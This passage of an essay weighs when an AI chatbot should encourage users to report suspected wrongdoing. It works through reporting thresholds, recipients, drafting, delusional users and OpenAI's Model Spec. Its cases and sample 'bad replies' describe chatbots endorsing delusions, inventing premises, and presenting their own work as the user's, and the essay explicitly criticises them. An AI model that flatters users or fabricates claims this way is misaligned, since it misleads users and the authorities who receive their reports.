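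Some invented numbers show how this goes wrong. Suppose 10% of transfers are laundering, and the warning sign appears in 90% of those and in 10% of honest transfers. If the bank reports only transfers with the sign, half of its reports are correct. Investigators concentrate on them and uncover 40% of the laundering the bank reports and 1% of the laundering it doesn't report. They catch about 36% of all laundering.

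A transfer without the warning sign still has a 1.2% chance of being laundering, and if it is, investigators have a 1% chance of discovering it. If a report costs the bank $100, the bank will report such a transfer only if the fine is above roughly $820,000. With a fine that large, it protects itself by reporting everything. Each report is then only 10% likely to be correct, which is what investigators would have assumed without it. They spread their effort evenly and catch about 8% of the laundering, the same share as if the bank had told them nothing.

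A developer could create the same problem by penalising a model only for missed escalations. The model would learn to urge a report whenever there was any chance the premise was true, and the people who received the reports would soon give its urging no weight.

Takáts's real-world evidence is only suggestive. Fines for failing to report and the number of reports both rose steeply, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then fell. But prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, tested the idea more directly with Italian data on bank inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure to report can therefore produce good reports as well as bad ones,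 at least at the levels Italy used.

The model also implies that making reports easier to file can make them worse, because the burden of reporting stops the bank from sending weak ones. Takáts proposed a fee for each report, whereas chatbots have made reporting easier by drafting a complaint in seconds. Stenberg rejected a fee for curl, partly because it would put off some people who had found real flaws. The European Ombudsman took a gentler approach. In October 2025 it began sending people who complained by email to an online form that explains what the office can investigate, and the share of complaints outside its mandate fell from about 67% to 47%. A chatbot could do something similar by asking the driver what he saw before it offers to write his letter.

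### Deriving a threshold

The costs of the two errors can be combined into a rule. Let *p* be the probability that the premise is true, *b* the benefit of a true report and *c* the cost of a false one. Both are measured against making no report, and both include the effects on everybody. On average, a report does *pb* of good and (1 − *p*)*c* of harm, so it is worth making when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*. Rearranging gives the evidential threshold:

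*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

The values in this table are illustrative, and only the ratio between *b* and *c* affects the result.

| Report | *b* | *c* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected gas leak | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| Confidential tip to a regulator | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Naming a person to the press | 2 | 3 | 60% |

The benefit depends on what the report adds. If ten neighbours have already called about the gas, another call may reduce *b* from 99 to 1, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

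The probability must also be for the specific claim the report would make. The lorry driver's photographs may make it 95% likely that something from the drums went into the ditch, but only 40% likely that his colleague knew it was poisonous. With these values, he has enough evidence to tell the regulator what he saw, but not enough to name his colleague to a newspaper as a deliberate polluter.

A model's advice only changes the chance that the user will report. If urging makes every user 40 percentage points more likely to report, whether or not the premise is true, it multiplies *b* and *c* equally and leaves the threshold unchanged. A mention can have a lower threshold because it lets the user decide based on what he knows. Suppose that after a mention of the regulator, 30% of users with a true premise report, but only 10% of those with a false one. The expected benefit is then 2.7 and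 the expected cost 0.1, so the threshold falls from 10% to 3.6%. The lower threshold suits the driver, who has seen the yard, but not the retired man, because the chatbot has made him as confident as somebody with real evidence.

### Reporting now or checking first

Often the user has a third option, which is to check the claim before deciding. Suppose a check always gives the right answer and costs *k*, and the delay costs *d* if the claim is true. Reporting immediately is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*. Checking first is worth *p*(*b* − *d*) − *k*, because the user then reports only if the claim is true. If *p* is above the threshold, checking first is better when

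(1 − *p*)*c* > *pd* + *k*

The left side is the expected harm from false reports that the check prevents, and the right side is the expected harm from the delay plus the burden of doing the check.

The billing clerk could tell a regulator about the charges now or first wait for April's list of corrections. Suppose a false report does 1 unit of harm, the chance that she is right (*p*) is 0.3, the harm from delay if she is right (*d*) is 1, and the burden of checking (*k*) is 0.1. Checking then prevents 0.7 units of expected harm and causes 0.4, so she should check. For the gas leak, if *p* is 0.05, *d* is 50 and *k* is still 0.1, checking prevents 0.95 units but causes 2.6, so the caller should ring immediately, even though she is probably wrong.

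If *p* is below the threshold, the alternative to checking is silence, and a check is worthwhile when *p*(*b* − *d*) > *k*. The two conditions together divide the probabilities into three ranges. The values for *d* and *k* are again illustrative.

| Report | *d* | *k* | Leave it | Check first | Report now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected gas leak | 50 | 0.1 | Below 0.2% | 0.2% to 1.8% | Above 1.8% |
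| Confidential tip to a regulator | 1 | 0.1 | Below 1.25% | 1.25% to 45% | Above 45% |
| Naming a person to the press | 0.5 | 0.1 | Below 6.7% | 6.7% to 83% | Above 83% |

The clerk should therefore report at any probability above 10% if she has no way to check first, but if she can check, she should do so unless the probability is above 45% or almost zero. For a story in the press, telling the regulator first can serve as the check, which may be one reason whistleblowing law usually expects it.

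Real checks make mistakes, which can cancel most of their value. Suppose April's list would confirm the clerk's suspicion in 90% of cases where it is true and in 5% of cases where it is false. Checking is then worth 2.025, compared with 2.0 for reporting immediately and 2.3 for a perfect check. Most of the advantage is lost because the check misses one true claim in ten, and missing a true claim does a lot of harm. Before proposing a check, a model should consider how often the check would reassure a user who was right.

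### How much a model's agreement proves

Estimating *p* is the difficult part, and users like Brooks relied largely on what a chatbot told them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why that is a mistake. Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that it appears more often when the claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose one in 1,000 claims of a certain kind is true, and a chatbot endorses 95% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones. Out of a million claims, it endorses 950 true ones and 799,200 false ones. An endorsed claim therefore has about a 0.12% chance of being true, barely higher than the 0.1% chance before the endorsement. If an independent test were used instead, and 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones passed it, a claim that passed would have about a 1.8% chance of being true. The chatbot accepts slightly more of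 the true claims than the test does, but its endorsement is much weaker evidence because it also accepts most of the false ones.

Under the illustrative thresholds, a probability of 1.8% is high enough to justify reporting a suspected gas leak but too low to justify a tip to a regulator. If a second independent test of the same quality agreed with the first, the probability would rise to about 24%, and a third would raise it to about 85%.

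Repeated endorsements don't combine in this way. If Brooks's 50 or so reality checks had been independent, 50 favourable answers would have raised a probability of one in 1,000 to about 84%, even from a chatbot this uncritical. They weren't independent, so together they provided little more evidence than one would have, though a person who has heard yes 50 times might understandably feel 84% sure.

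### The same advice to a million people

A human adviser who recommends the police too readily may cause a handful of bad reports in a career. A popular chatbot gives similar advice to so many people that even a small error rate can overwhelm a police force, regulator or newsroom with bad reports.

Suppose users bring a chatbot 1,000,000 suspicions, of which 2% are true, and everyone it urges to report does so. It urges a report for 90% of the true suspicions and 10% of the false ones. Users then file 18,000 true reports and 98,000 false ones, so only 15.5% of reports are well founded, even though the chatbot judged nine out of ten suspicions correctly. If it urged a report for only 1% of the false suspicions, users would file 9,800 false reports, and about 65% of all reports would be well founded.

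The improvement benefits the accused and the staff who read the letters, and it also benefits victims when the recipient can't investigate everything. Both versions send the same 18,000 true reports, but if investigators can look into only 20,000 reports and can't tell which are best, they reach about 3,100 true ones under the first version and nearly 13,000 under the second.

Good investigators would do better than chance, so the gap would be smaller in practice. But a threshold based on each report separately leaves out the attention that a false report takes from true ones. This harm grows as the recipient receives more reports. Curl could handle reports that were 15% likely to be real when it received a few a week, but not so easily when it received more than one a day. The threshold for urging people to contact an agency should therefore rise when that agency is overloaded, though few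 developers would know when that was.

### Objections to the arithmetic

Nobody can measure how many wasted hours at a regulator equal one poisoned stream, and people who have suffered from false accusations will choose different values from people whose complaints nobody believed. The formula is still useful where all reasonable values lead to the same decision. With *b* at 9, letting *c* range from 0.5 to 3 moves the threshold for a tip from about 5% to 25%. The driver is above that whole range and the retired man is far below it. Only the cases in between depend on whose values we use, and in many of those a quick check is the best choice anyway.

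The probabilities may be a greater problem than the values. A model's estimate that a claim is 30% likely to be true isn't based on any measurement, and most users have no better estimate. The model can start with a rate from the recipient's records and adjust it for the evidence in front of it. About 15% of security reports to curl are real in a good year, and the European Ombudsman opened inquiries into about 14% of the complaints that arrived in 2025. But these rates cover only claims that people decided to report, and the suspicions people bring to a chatbot may be weaker or stronger. If a plausible range for *p* runs from well below the threshold to well above it, the model should tell the user that and look for a way to check the claim instead of picking a number in the middle.

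The formula also seems to favor reporting grand claims. If *b* is large enough, even a tiny probability justifies a report, so a chatbot could lower the threshold by exaggerating the stakes. Brooks believed that banks and governments were in danger. If the benefit of warning them was a million times the harm of a wasted email, then by the formula he should have written if there was one chance in a million that he was right.

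The mistake here is to treat the size of the danger as the benefit of the report. Brooks had no recovered key or repeatable method to give the NSA. Even if his theory had been correct, his email would have given the agency almost nothing to act on, so *b* was close to zero. Someone who smells gas can give an address. Before letting high stakes lower the threshold, a model should assess what the recipient could do with this report that it couldn't do without it.

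A model can encourage users to report incomplete evidence, because investigating is the recipient's job and users often can't do it themselves. The driver can't test the water, and the clerk can't question patients. This is the main reason a regulator's threshold should be much lower than a newspaper's. But investigators have limited time. The EDPS had to answer 20 misdirected complaints for each one it could consider, and curl stopped accepting reports for a month. A model therefore shouldn't send them claims that a single question to the user would have eliminated.

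Adding up harms and benefits can also obscure who bears the harms. If the driver reports, people downstream get cleaner water, but he may lose his job. The benefits might outweigh the harms even if reporting would ruin him, and he never agreed to make that sacrifice. The model can tell him that his evidence is strong enough for the regulator, but it is his decision whether to take the risk.

The most serious objection is that the formula can be unfair to the person accused. Suppose a newspaper story would benefit so many readers that *b* rises from 2 to 97 while *c* remains 3. The threshold for naming someone falls from 60% to 3%, so the formula would justify publishing an accusation that is 97% likely to be false. Most people would say that this wrongs the accused, however many readers gain. We could raise *c* until the answer looked acceptable, but then we would only be using the arithmetic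 to restate a judgement we had already made.

A defender of the formula can reply that victims have rights too, and that refusing to act on moderate evidence leaves some of them unprotected. This is a good argument for a low threshold when the report goes to an investigator, who can protect the victim and hear the accused before deciding anything. It is much weaker for publication, which punishes the accused before anyone has heard them. The formula should therefore be used for reports to bodies that investigate, while publicly naming a person should require a minimum standard of evidence, however much others might benefit. The level of that minimum is a moral question, and 60% is probably too low.

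## Choosing the recipient and wording the advice

Evidence that is good enough for one recipient may be useless to another. An environmental inspector could use the lorry driver's photographs to decide where to take a water sample. A police control room could do little with them at eleven at night, and a newspaper would first want to know what was in the drums. So after checking the premise, an AI still has to work out who could act on the evidence and what the user might risk by reporting it to them.

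### The channels compared

| Channel | What it can act on | What it needs from the user | Main risk to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency services | Danger to life, or a crime in progress | A location and what is happening | Very little, if the call is honest |
| Employer's internal channel | Problems the employer can correct | Specific facts, soon | Retaliation, or a warning to the wrongdoer |
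| Lawyer or whistleblower advice line | The user's own position and options | A frank account, including its weak points | A lawyer's fee, or some delay |
| Regulator | Breaches within its remit | Dates, places, transactions and the people involved | Exposure as the source |
| Police, outside an emergency | Suspected crimes | What the user saw, and when | Having to testify, or conflict with the accused |
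| Software maker or security response team | A flaw that its engineers can reproduce | Steps that trigger the flaw in a current version | Public rejection, or legal threats |
| The press | Matters of public interest that a journalist can verify | Documents or other evidence | Identification, dismissal or a breach of contract |

In an emergency, the reply should start with the phone number. The FBI takes tips about terrorism and federal crimes around the clock, but it tells anyone who knows of imminent danger to call 911 or the local police. *About the Whistleblowing Advice Line*, from the British children's charity NSPCC, gives the equivalent advice to ring 999. A model that doesn't know the user's country can say "your local emergency number" instead of guessing.

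*Raising a Whistleblowing Concern*, by Protect, a British charity that advises whistleblowers, suggests raising problems at work inside the organisation first, because an employer can act faster than an outside body. The user doesn't have to start with their line manager, and the audit or HR department, or a trustee they know, may be a better choice.

A worker can skip this step if, as Sissela Bok argued, there isn't enough time or managers are part of the problem. A worker can also skip it if the employer punishes people who complain. NSPCC's *Dedicated Whistleblowing Advice Line* lists further reasons to seek outside help, such as the lack of a clear procedure or an earlier concern that nobody acted on. The billing clerk works at a small clinic, where the only person above her may be the manager she suspects. A model can't tell whether any of these reasons apply, but it can ask her what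 happened to the last person who complained.

An advice line is the safest suggestion for a worker with incomplete evidence, because he can call one without accusing anyone. Protect, which runs one, asks people to ring before they contact a regulator or the media. It says its advisers explain the law and the options but don't review documents or investigate. They could tell the driver how to protect his job, but not whether his photographs prove anything.

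Regulators want different things from a tip, and many publish their criteria. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, explains in its *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) that tips are likely to reach an investigator if they are specific, credible and timely, and identify the people involved or give examples of fraudulent transactions. The person reporting doesn't have to work for the company. Anyone who submits three or more frivolous tips risks a ban from the whistleblower programme, so a chatbot that encourages weak reports could deprive a user of the chance to make a good one later.

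The police are the natural choice for theft, violence or threats. For pollution or false billing, a specialist body usually has better powers to inspect, and it can bring in the police itself. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, assigns each whistleblower a point of contact, who may suggest a separate report to the police or another regulator. A user who picks a slightly wrong recipient may therefore still reach the right one.

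Software flaws go to whoever maintains the software, and maintainers may specify how to report them. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* directs serious reports to a website called HackerOne rather than email, because the team loses track of emailed reports. It also lists many kinds of bug that the project doesn't count as security problems, and a model can check this list before the user writes a report. The project publishes every report after dealing with it, valid or not, so a user who submits a flaw that a chatbot invented will leave a public record of it. If a company has a history of threatening people who report flaws, CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests using a coordinator as a neutral go-between, who can also keep the reporter's name from the company. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, acts as a coordinator itself.

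Journalists need evidence that they can verify. CBS News asks for facts and documents rather than opinion or conjecture, and warns that it can't act on every tip. The Freedom of the Press Foundation advises sources to keep off work devices, accounts and networks, because an employer may log even a visit to a newspaper's tip page. It also warns that a source could be identified by documents that only one employee could have opened, or by details hidden in files. A user needs to hear this early, because an employer may also log a chatbot conversation on a work laptop.

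Users often ask to stay anonymous without realising what they give up. The recipient of a confidential report knows the user's name and promises to keep it secret, whereas nobody knows who made an anonymous report, so nobody can ask a follow-up question. Protect adds that an anonymous worker will struggle to claim legal protection later, because he can't show that he made the report. A confidential report is usually the better first suggestion, although no recipient can guarantee secrecy. The SEC, for instance, may have to produce documents in court that reveal a source.

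### How strongly to advise

The thresholds for different recipients tell a model whether the evidence is good enough. They translate into four kinds of advice.

| Advice | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advise waiting | The claim rests on the model's own statements, or a safe check will soon settle it | The clerk, a week before April's corrections arrive |
| Mention | The user saw something real, but an innocent explanation fits about as well | A single photograph of an unlabelled drum |
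| Suggest | The evidence clears the threshold for that recipient | The driver's nine photographs |
| Urge | Delay could cause serious harm, or the law requires a report | A smell of gas, or a teacher who sees a pupil's bruises |

Advice to wait should include a reason and an end date, such as "Hold off until April's list arrives, then report whatever is still unexplained." If the AI only tells the clerk "You may want to gather more information first," she could wait for a year or start looking through patients' files.

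A model should strengthen its advice only when the evidence or the danger changes. If the driver says he is nervous about his job, the model has reason to discuss confidentiality, but not to press him harder. It also should not strengthen its advice just because the conversation has been long.

A user who asks how to report something has usually already decided to do it, and the contact details are public. Withholding them until he proves his case would fail a user who has good grounds to report. The model should answer in words that don't confirm the premise. For example, "The Environment Agency takes reports of suspected pollution" is true whether or not the user's suspicion is correct. The model can then add one sentence about the weakest part of the evidence. If the model made that part up, it has to correct it before giving the contact details.

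The model needs more justification for suggesting a report when the user hasn't thought of it. The suggestion makes the model appear to approve of reporting, and a person who only wanted to know whether a chemical was dangerous may suddenly feel responsible for protecting a river from it. The model should name the facts that prompted the suggestion, all of which should come from the user, and mention the main risk to him. Then it should drop the subject unless he returns to it. Many people with good claims don't know that anyone deals with the problem, and if this is plainly true of the user, saying nothing would be worse than suggesting a report.

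### Drafting the report

Several ombudsmen, who investigate complaints about public bodies, now publish broadly similar advice on using AI to write to them. The Irish Office of the Ombudsman's *Policy on the Use of AI tools to prepare material for correspondence* says the most important information anyone can provide is a clear, simple account in their own words. The Queensland Ombudsman's *Using AI tools for complaints* tells people they needn't write a long letter or cite legislation. The Scottish Public Services Ombudsman's *Using AI* warns that AI can change the focus of a complaint. The letter may then request the wrong thing even if every sentence in it is true, which makes the error easy to miss.

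Careless drafting can also slow the user's own case. Lipson reports in *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* that the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service blames delays on letters citing invented laws and rulings.

Ombudsman WA's *Using AI to write complaints* (2026), from Western Australia, goes further and supplies a prompt. It asks the AI for a simple, clear complaint that explains in the user's own voice what happened and what the user wants. This is a good start, but it doesn't forbid the AI to add facts, which is the more dangerous fault in a report that accuses somebody. A model helping with such a report could follow these rules:

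1. Ask the user for a fresh account of what happened, and draft from that instead of from the earlier conversation.
2. Put what the user saw first, and mark anything the user concluded from it as a conclusion.
3. Give a date and a source for each fact.
4. Leave out any test result, law or credential that the user can't personally vouch for.
5. State what the user doesn't know, including innocent explanations that remain open.
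6. Disclose the AI's part if the recipient requires it or if the AI did any of the analysis.

For the clerk, the result might read:

> I handle billing at the clinic. In March, it charged insurers $120 for each of 14 sessions that its calendar marks as cancelled. I have listed the dates below. The therapist was away on two of those days. One patient told me by phone that he had not attended since February. Staff entered the charges after the cancellations. An AI chatbot flagged this, and I checked the times myself. I suspect the clinic billed for treatment it did not give, but I don't know whether some patients had video sessions. The calendar and billing records are in the clinic's scheduling system.

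The letter gives an investigator places to look, and the clerk could defend every line of it in an interview. It also discloses what the chatbot did, whereas ChatGPT's disclosure packages for Allan Brooks presented the chatbot's work as his own. A letter to a regulator hardly needs to mention an AI that only corrected spelling, but software projects can be stricter. The maintainers of Django, a toolkit for building websites, require people to disclose any AI help with a security report and verify its accuracy, according to Socket's *Django Joins curl in Pushing Back on AI Slop Security Reports*. They also forbid placeholder code and invented features, which can look convincing to a user who doesn't program.

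### Sending it for the user

Some assistants can send the finished report from the user's email account. This removes the last pause in which the user might notice a mistake, so the assistant needs to restore it. "Deal with this" isn't permission to accuse somebody. Before it sends anything, the assistant should show the user the final text and confirm:

- the recipient and the exact address, taken from the recipient's own website;
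- the account it will send from, which should not belong to the employer;
- every attachment, along with any hidden details that could identify the user;
- whether the user wants to give a name;
- that the user has read the text and believes it.

Email may be the wrong method. A security report emailed to curl could get lost in an inbox, and the SEC asks people to submit a tip by only one method because duplicates cause confusion and delay. For anyone seeking a reward, the SEC's form includes a declaration under penalty of perjury that the person must sign personally. An assistant can fill in the rest of the form, but it must leave the declaration to the user. According to the SEC's *Filing Guidance and Confidentiality*, knowingly false statements to the agency can bring criminal sanctions, and a user who never read the text may have trouble saying what he knew.

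An assistant should get the user's permission for each message it sends. If it sends daily follow-ups to an agency that hasn't replied, or copies in a journalist, without asking, it has begun to report autonomously. After sending a message, it should tell the user exactly what it sent and whether the mail system accepted it. Otherwise, if sending failed, the user may wait weeks for an answer to a letter that nobody received.

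If a user wants to send a dramatic accusation at three in the morning and nobody is in danger, the assistant can offer to save the draft until he has slept, since the delay will do almost no harm to a sound report.

### When the user may be delusional or manic

A model can't diagnose anyone from a chat. Sleeplessness, rapid messages and a sense of mission may be signs of mania, but they can also appear in an inventor whose work is going well. The model can often reply safely without deciding which explanation is right.

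Clinicians agree that a chatbot shouldn't endorse a delusion, but they differ more on whether it should question one. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) consulted five psychologists and psychiatrists and wrote seven criteria for replies to users with psychosis. A reply fails if it labels the user or the belief as delusional, validates the belief, embellishes it or gives advice in line with it. It also fails if it challenges the belief, keeps the user talking about it, doesn't recommend professional help or gives any other advice. The reason for not challenging the belief is that doing so may send the person looking for more evidence. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin gives fairly similar advice in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. He recommends not encouraging the belief but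 staying nonjudgmental, because a direct challenge can cause distrust.

Therapists do question delusions. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that guidelines for clinicians encourage patients to re-evaluate their beliefs, and *AI psychosis is not a new threat* describes treatment as a balance of support and gentle confrontation. But a therapist can see how the patient reacts and follow up at the next appointment. A chatbot can't do either, so it makes sense for it to leave questioning the user's beliefs to a clinician.

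The model should withdraw its own false claims but avoid arguing about the rest. Telling the retired man that it invented the foreign contractor might count as a challenge on a strict reading of the criteria, but if it says nothing, he will go on relying on its earlier endorsement.

Naming an agency goes along with the belief. If a man thinks spies are outside, he will take the address of an intelligence service as a sign that such services handle cases like his. The model should instead point him to a clinician and to somebody he trusts, and suggest a break from the conversation. This matches the first response that the psychiatrist Adrian Preda recommends to clinicians, which covers safety, a clinical assessment and a pause in harmful use of AI. Epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) summarises the American Psychological Association's 2026 guide for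 patients, which also recommends limiting chatbot use so that it doesn't crowd out sleep or company. If he may hurt himself or somebody else, he needs the emergency services or a crisis line.

Refusing to name an agency may look to the user like part of the plot, and he could find the address in seconds anyway. It helps if the model honestly explains that it won't suggest a recipient because it supplied the main claim and had no basis for it. It shouldn't pretend that no such agency exists.

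*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina and Nihalani, 2026) found that delusional framing made models intervene for safety up to 4.5 times less often. The failures tracked how far a model had accepted the user's premises, rather than how much it had validated the user's feelings, so it seems safe for a model to tell the man that three weeks of worry must have been exhausting. Telling models to assess the user's distress made the problem worse. Explicit guidance on how to respond to delusions worked, but it depended on software that first had to recognise the delusion, and that software was unreliable on the models that most needed the guidance.

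People with severe mental illness are also often victims of real crimes. *Criminal Victimisation in People with Severe Mental Illness* surveyed 956 Dutch outpatients and found that 47% had been victims of crime in the past year. They were physically assaulted at nearly five times the rate of comparable members of the public. Suppose a woman writes that her neighbours broadcast her thoughts, and that one of them hit her on Tuesday. Her belief about the broadcasts doesn't make the assault unlikely. A model that applied Reese and colleagues' criteria to the whole message would send her only to a clinician, with no questions about the assault.

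The model should respond to her report of assault as it would to anyone else's. It can ask whether she is hurt and whether he is there now, then tell her that the police deal with assaults. Telling only a clinician may not be enough. *Please tell me what happened*, a study of 353 Dutch patients with psychotic disorders, found that patients had told a health professional about roughly half of the personal crimes they reported, but their psychiatrists knew about only 16%. The police may not believe her. A British study in the review *Mental health and routine police work* found that people with mental health problems had mostly negative experiences when they reported crimes. She might do better if she brings a friend and starts with what happened on Tuesday.

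### Three sample replies

The driver has described the nine photographs and asks whether this is serious. His evidence is strong, and he hasn't mentioned reporting. A good reply would be:

> It could be. Your photographs show the same person emptying drums into the ditch on three evenings. I can't tell what was in them, but the Environment Agency can test the water and check whether the firm has a permit, so it may be worth showing them the photographs. If you're worried about your job, you could first ring the charity Protect, which gives free advice. I wouldn't go back for samples. Would you like help writing down what you saw each evening?

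A bad reply would be:

> There may well be an innocent explanation, such as rinse water. I can't give legal advice. You could raise it with your manager if it continues.

Each sentence in the bad reply is defensible, but the reply as a whole gives him nobody to contact except a manager who may have ordered the dumping. The good reply suggests making a report and explains which facts justify it, without calling the colleague a criminal.

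The clerk has partial evidence. She writes that she has decided to report the clinic and asks where to send the letter. A good reply would be:

> The insurers that paid for the sessions can check the charges and ask the patients. Before writing to them, I'd check whether April's corrections, which you'll process next week anyway, reverse the 14 charges. If they don't, I'd report the charges. I'd leave out the $20,000 a year, because I worked it out from a single month. I'd also leave out the idea that your manager chose that billing code to hide something, because I had no basis for saying that investigators recognise the code.

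A bad reply would be:

> You've uncovered a $20,000-a-year fraud, and your manager could destroy the evidence at any moment. Copy the patients' files tonight. I've drafted letters to the insurers and the local TV station.

The good reply answers her question before advising her to wait. The bad reply presents the chatbot's guesses as findings and gives her instructions that could get her sacked.

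The retired man asks whom to warn about the contractor. The model invented that premise, so its reply has to begin with a retraction:

> I'm asking you not to report the contractor, because I made that part up without any evidence. I also suggested that somebody was testing the grid. If you search our chat for "grid", you'll see that I used the word first. I'm sorry. You've put three weeks into this. Your log does show when the lights flickered, and a loose connection can cause flickering and start a fire, so I'd like you to call an electrician today. Is there someone you trust who could sit with you and talk this over?

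A bad reply would be:

> You're right to be careful. I can't currently confirm the contractor's involvement. If you're still concerned, the security service accepts information from the public about threats to infrastructure.

"I can't confirm" sounds as if the model knows more than it can say, and the last sentence tells the man where to take a theory that the model should have withdrawn. The good reply names each false claim and gives him a way to check the retraction for himself. It also tells him who to contact about the flickering lights, which are a real problem. If the model can no longer see the start of the conversation, it should admit that and still suggest the search. It shouldn't try to explain why it went wrong, because it would probably be inventing the explanation too.

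He may answer that somebody has ordered the chatbot to say this. The model can briefly repeat the retraction once and return to the electrician and the person he trusts, since another hour of debate would only give him more material.

### When an authority doesn't answer

Many recipients stay silent as a matter of policy. The SEC generally can't disclose whether an investigation exists, partly to protect people who face unfounded accusations. The City of San Francisco's *Whistleblower report status* tells people to expect no notifications and to look up their report with a tracking number. MNsure, Minnesota's health insurance marketplace, reviews every report but doesn't investigate them all, and state privacy law generally prevents it from giving updates on active investigations. Other recipients do respond. The FCA gives feedback on the outcome to whistleblowers who request it, according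 to its *Whistleblowing qualitative assessment survey 2022*. People who report anonymously shouldn't expect feedback. In Scotland's health service, they receive none and can't ask for a review of how the organisation handled their concern, according to the *FAQs* of INWO, the service's whistleblowing watchdog.

Silence is therefore common whether a report is good or bad, so it is weak evidence either way. Suppose a claim is 30% likely to be true, and an agency leaves 90% of true reports and 95% of false ones unanswered for a month. After a month without a reply, the claim is still about 29% likely to be true.

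People who report software flaws can misread silence too, as users like Brooks do. CERT/CC's *Somebody Stops Replying* recounts how Ammar Askar reported a flaw that let anyone crash a Minecraft server. The game's maker, Mojang, ignored two requests for an update, so he concluded that it hadn't tried to fix the flaw and published the details. Mojang had tried, but hadn't tested its fix against his demonstration. He later wrote that he should probably have sent a final warning.

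When a software maker stops replying, CERT/CC recommends continuing to try to reach it, because silence often means only that people have turned to other priorities. It treats the company as unresponsive once an agreed publication date has passed and there have been at least two weeks of silence, or after six weeks without a reply if no date was agreed. The person can then bring in a coordinator, or send the company a copy of the report a few days before publishing it.

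A model can advise a user who has sent a report to first make sure it arrived. The SEC's online portal, for example, issues a confirmation number at once, but the SEC doesn't acknowledge paper forms. The user should then check that the recipient handles this kind of matter, wait as long as the recipient says it needs, and send one short follow-up with the reference number and any new facts. If the danger becomes immediate, the user should call emergency services without waiting for the regulator.

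In UK law, an unanswered report to a regulator can help to justify going to the press. But it doesn't make the evidence any stronger, so a claim that was too weak for a newspaper before the report is still too weak unless the user has learned something new. A model could tell the user: "Not hearing back doesn't mean that they've dismissed your report or that you were right. Have you seen anything new since you wrote?"

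## Writing the rule into a behaviour specification

A behaviour specification sets out the general rules that a developer trains its models to follow. OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, bars the model from reporting anyone on its own initiative. It gives much less guidance on when the model may encourage a user to report someone.

### OpenAI's rules of October 2025

In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI gives its rules different levels of authority. *Root* rules apply in every conversation, and nobody can switch them off. A business that builds a product on the model, or *operator*, can change rules at the developer level and below, and users can change those at the user level. (OpenAI calls operators "developers".)

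| Rule | Level | Effect on advice about reporting |
|---|---|---|
| No other objectives | Root | The model may not act as an enforcer of laws or morality |
| Control and communicate side effects | Root | It must limit and disclose the effects of its actions, such as sending emails |
| Try to prevent imminent real-world harm | Root | It should speak up about danger |
| Do not encourage self-harm, delusions, or mania | Root | It must not affirm ungrounded beliefs that could cause distress |
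| Provide information without giving regulated advice | Developer | It should explain the law but leave definitive advice to a lawyer |
| Do not lie; Don't be sycophantic | User | It should be frank about its abilities and not change the facts to agree with the user |

OpenAI added the first of these rules in September 2025, four months after Allan Brooks wrote to the NSA. The rule limits the model to goals that follow from its instructions. It forbids goals such as earning revenue for OpenAI, avoiding shutdown, or "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", which includes whistleblowing and vigilantism. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) justifies this limit by arguing that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale.

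OpenAI keeps some power to report cases itself. According to a comment beneath the rule, automated monitoring looks for violations of the company's usage policies, and the company may refer the most dangerous cases to the police after human review. This is easier to defend than autonomous reporting, because a person reviews the case and the evidence is often the user's own words. But software still determines which conversations the reviewers see. Users who took part in the wrongdoing, such as a driver who delivered the chemicals before he realised where they went, could also be deterred from discussing it with the AI if they might be referred to the police.

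Referral doesn't replace a report by the user. OpenAI monitors for people misusing the product, so a user who describes a neighbour's crime shouldn't assume that OpenAI will tell anyone. If the model lets him believe otherwise, the crime could go unreported.

OpenAI's examples of emergencies come closest to advice about reporting. When a user smells gas, the approved reply is that they "might consider" leaving and then calling the emergency services or the gas provider. When a user sees someone lingering outside at night, the approved reply lists steps to take "immediately", starting with a call to the emergency services. The first reply is less urgent, although a gas leak is at least as dangerous. The gentler wording probably comes from an instruction not to be "prescriptive about the solution", which is poor guidance for a gas leak. OpenAI also gives an unacceptable reply to the second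 user, labelled "Overstepping", in which the model says it is contacting the police itself.

The rule on delusions has two examples about a user who thinks that television newscasters can read their thoughts. If the user seems calm, the model may ask about times when the newscasters didn't mention anything related to those thoughts. If the user is distressed, it should suggest talking to a clinician or someone they trust. The first reply gently questions the belief, which the clinicians consulted by Reese and colleagues think a chatbot should avoid. Neither example involves a user who wants to warn an authority, but another does involve a risky action. A user who hasn't slept for two nights asks for flights to Iceland to "connect the final dots". Instead of searching for flights, the model encourages them to rest and talk to someone they trust. By analogy, it should be slow to help a sleepless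 user send a discovery to a security agency.

On legal questions, the model should give information and a short disclaimer. OpenAI also marks a reply offering an investor little more than a disclaimer as a violation. By the same standard, "I can't give legal advice" would be an inadequate answer to the lorry driver.

The rules on actions are less protective than they look. A model should minimise irreversible effects, and when it asks for confirmation it should explain what it will send and to whom. But it needn't pause for approval if an action is logically necessary to carry out the request. If the billing clerk says "send my complaint to the insurer", sending the email is necessary, so the rules don't clearly require the model to show her the final text first. The model should show it to her anyway, because the complaint accuses her manager of fraud.

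### What OpenAI has changed since

According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025, before the latest rewrite. When a credible risk arises, the model should encourage these users to involve parents, guardians or other trusted adults and professionals. This is the clearest instruction to direct a user to outside help, but it covers only teenagers, and most of the people it lists aren't authorities.

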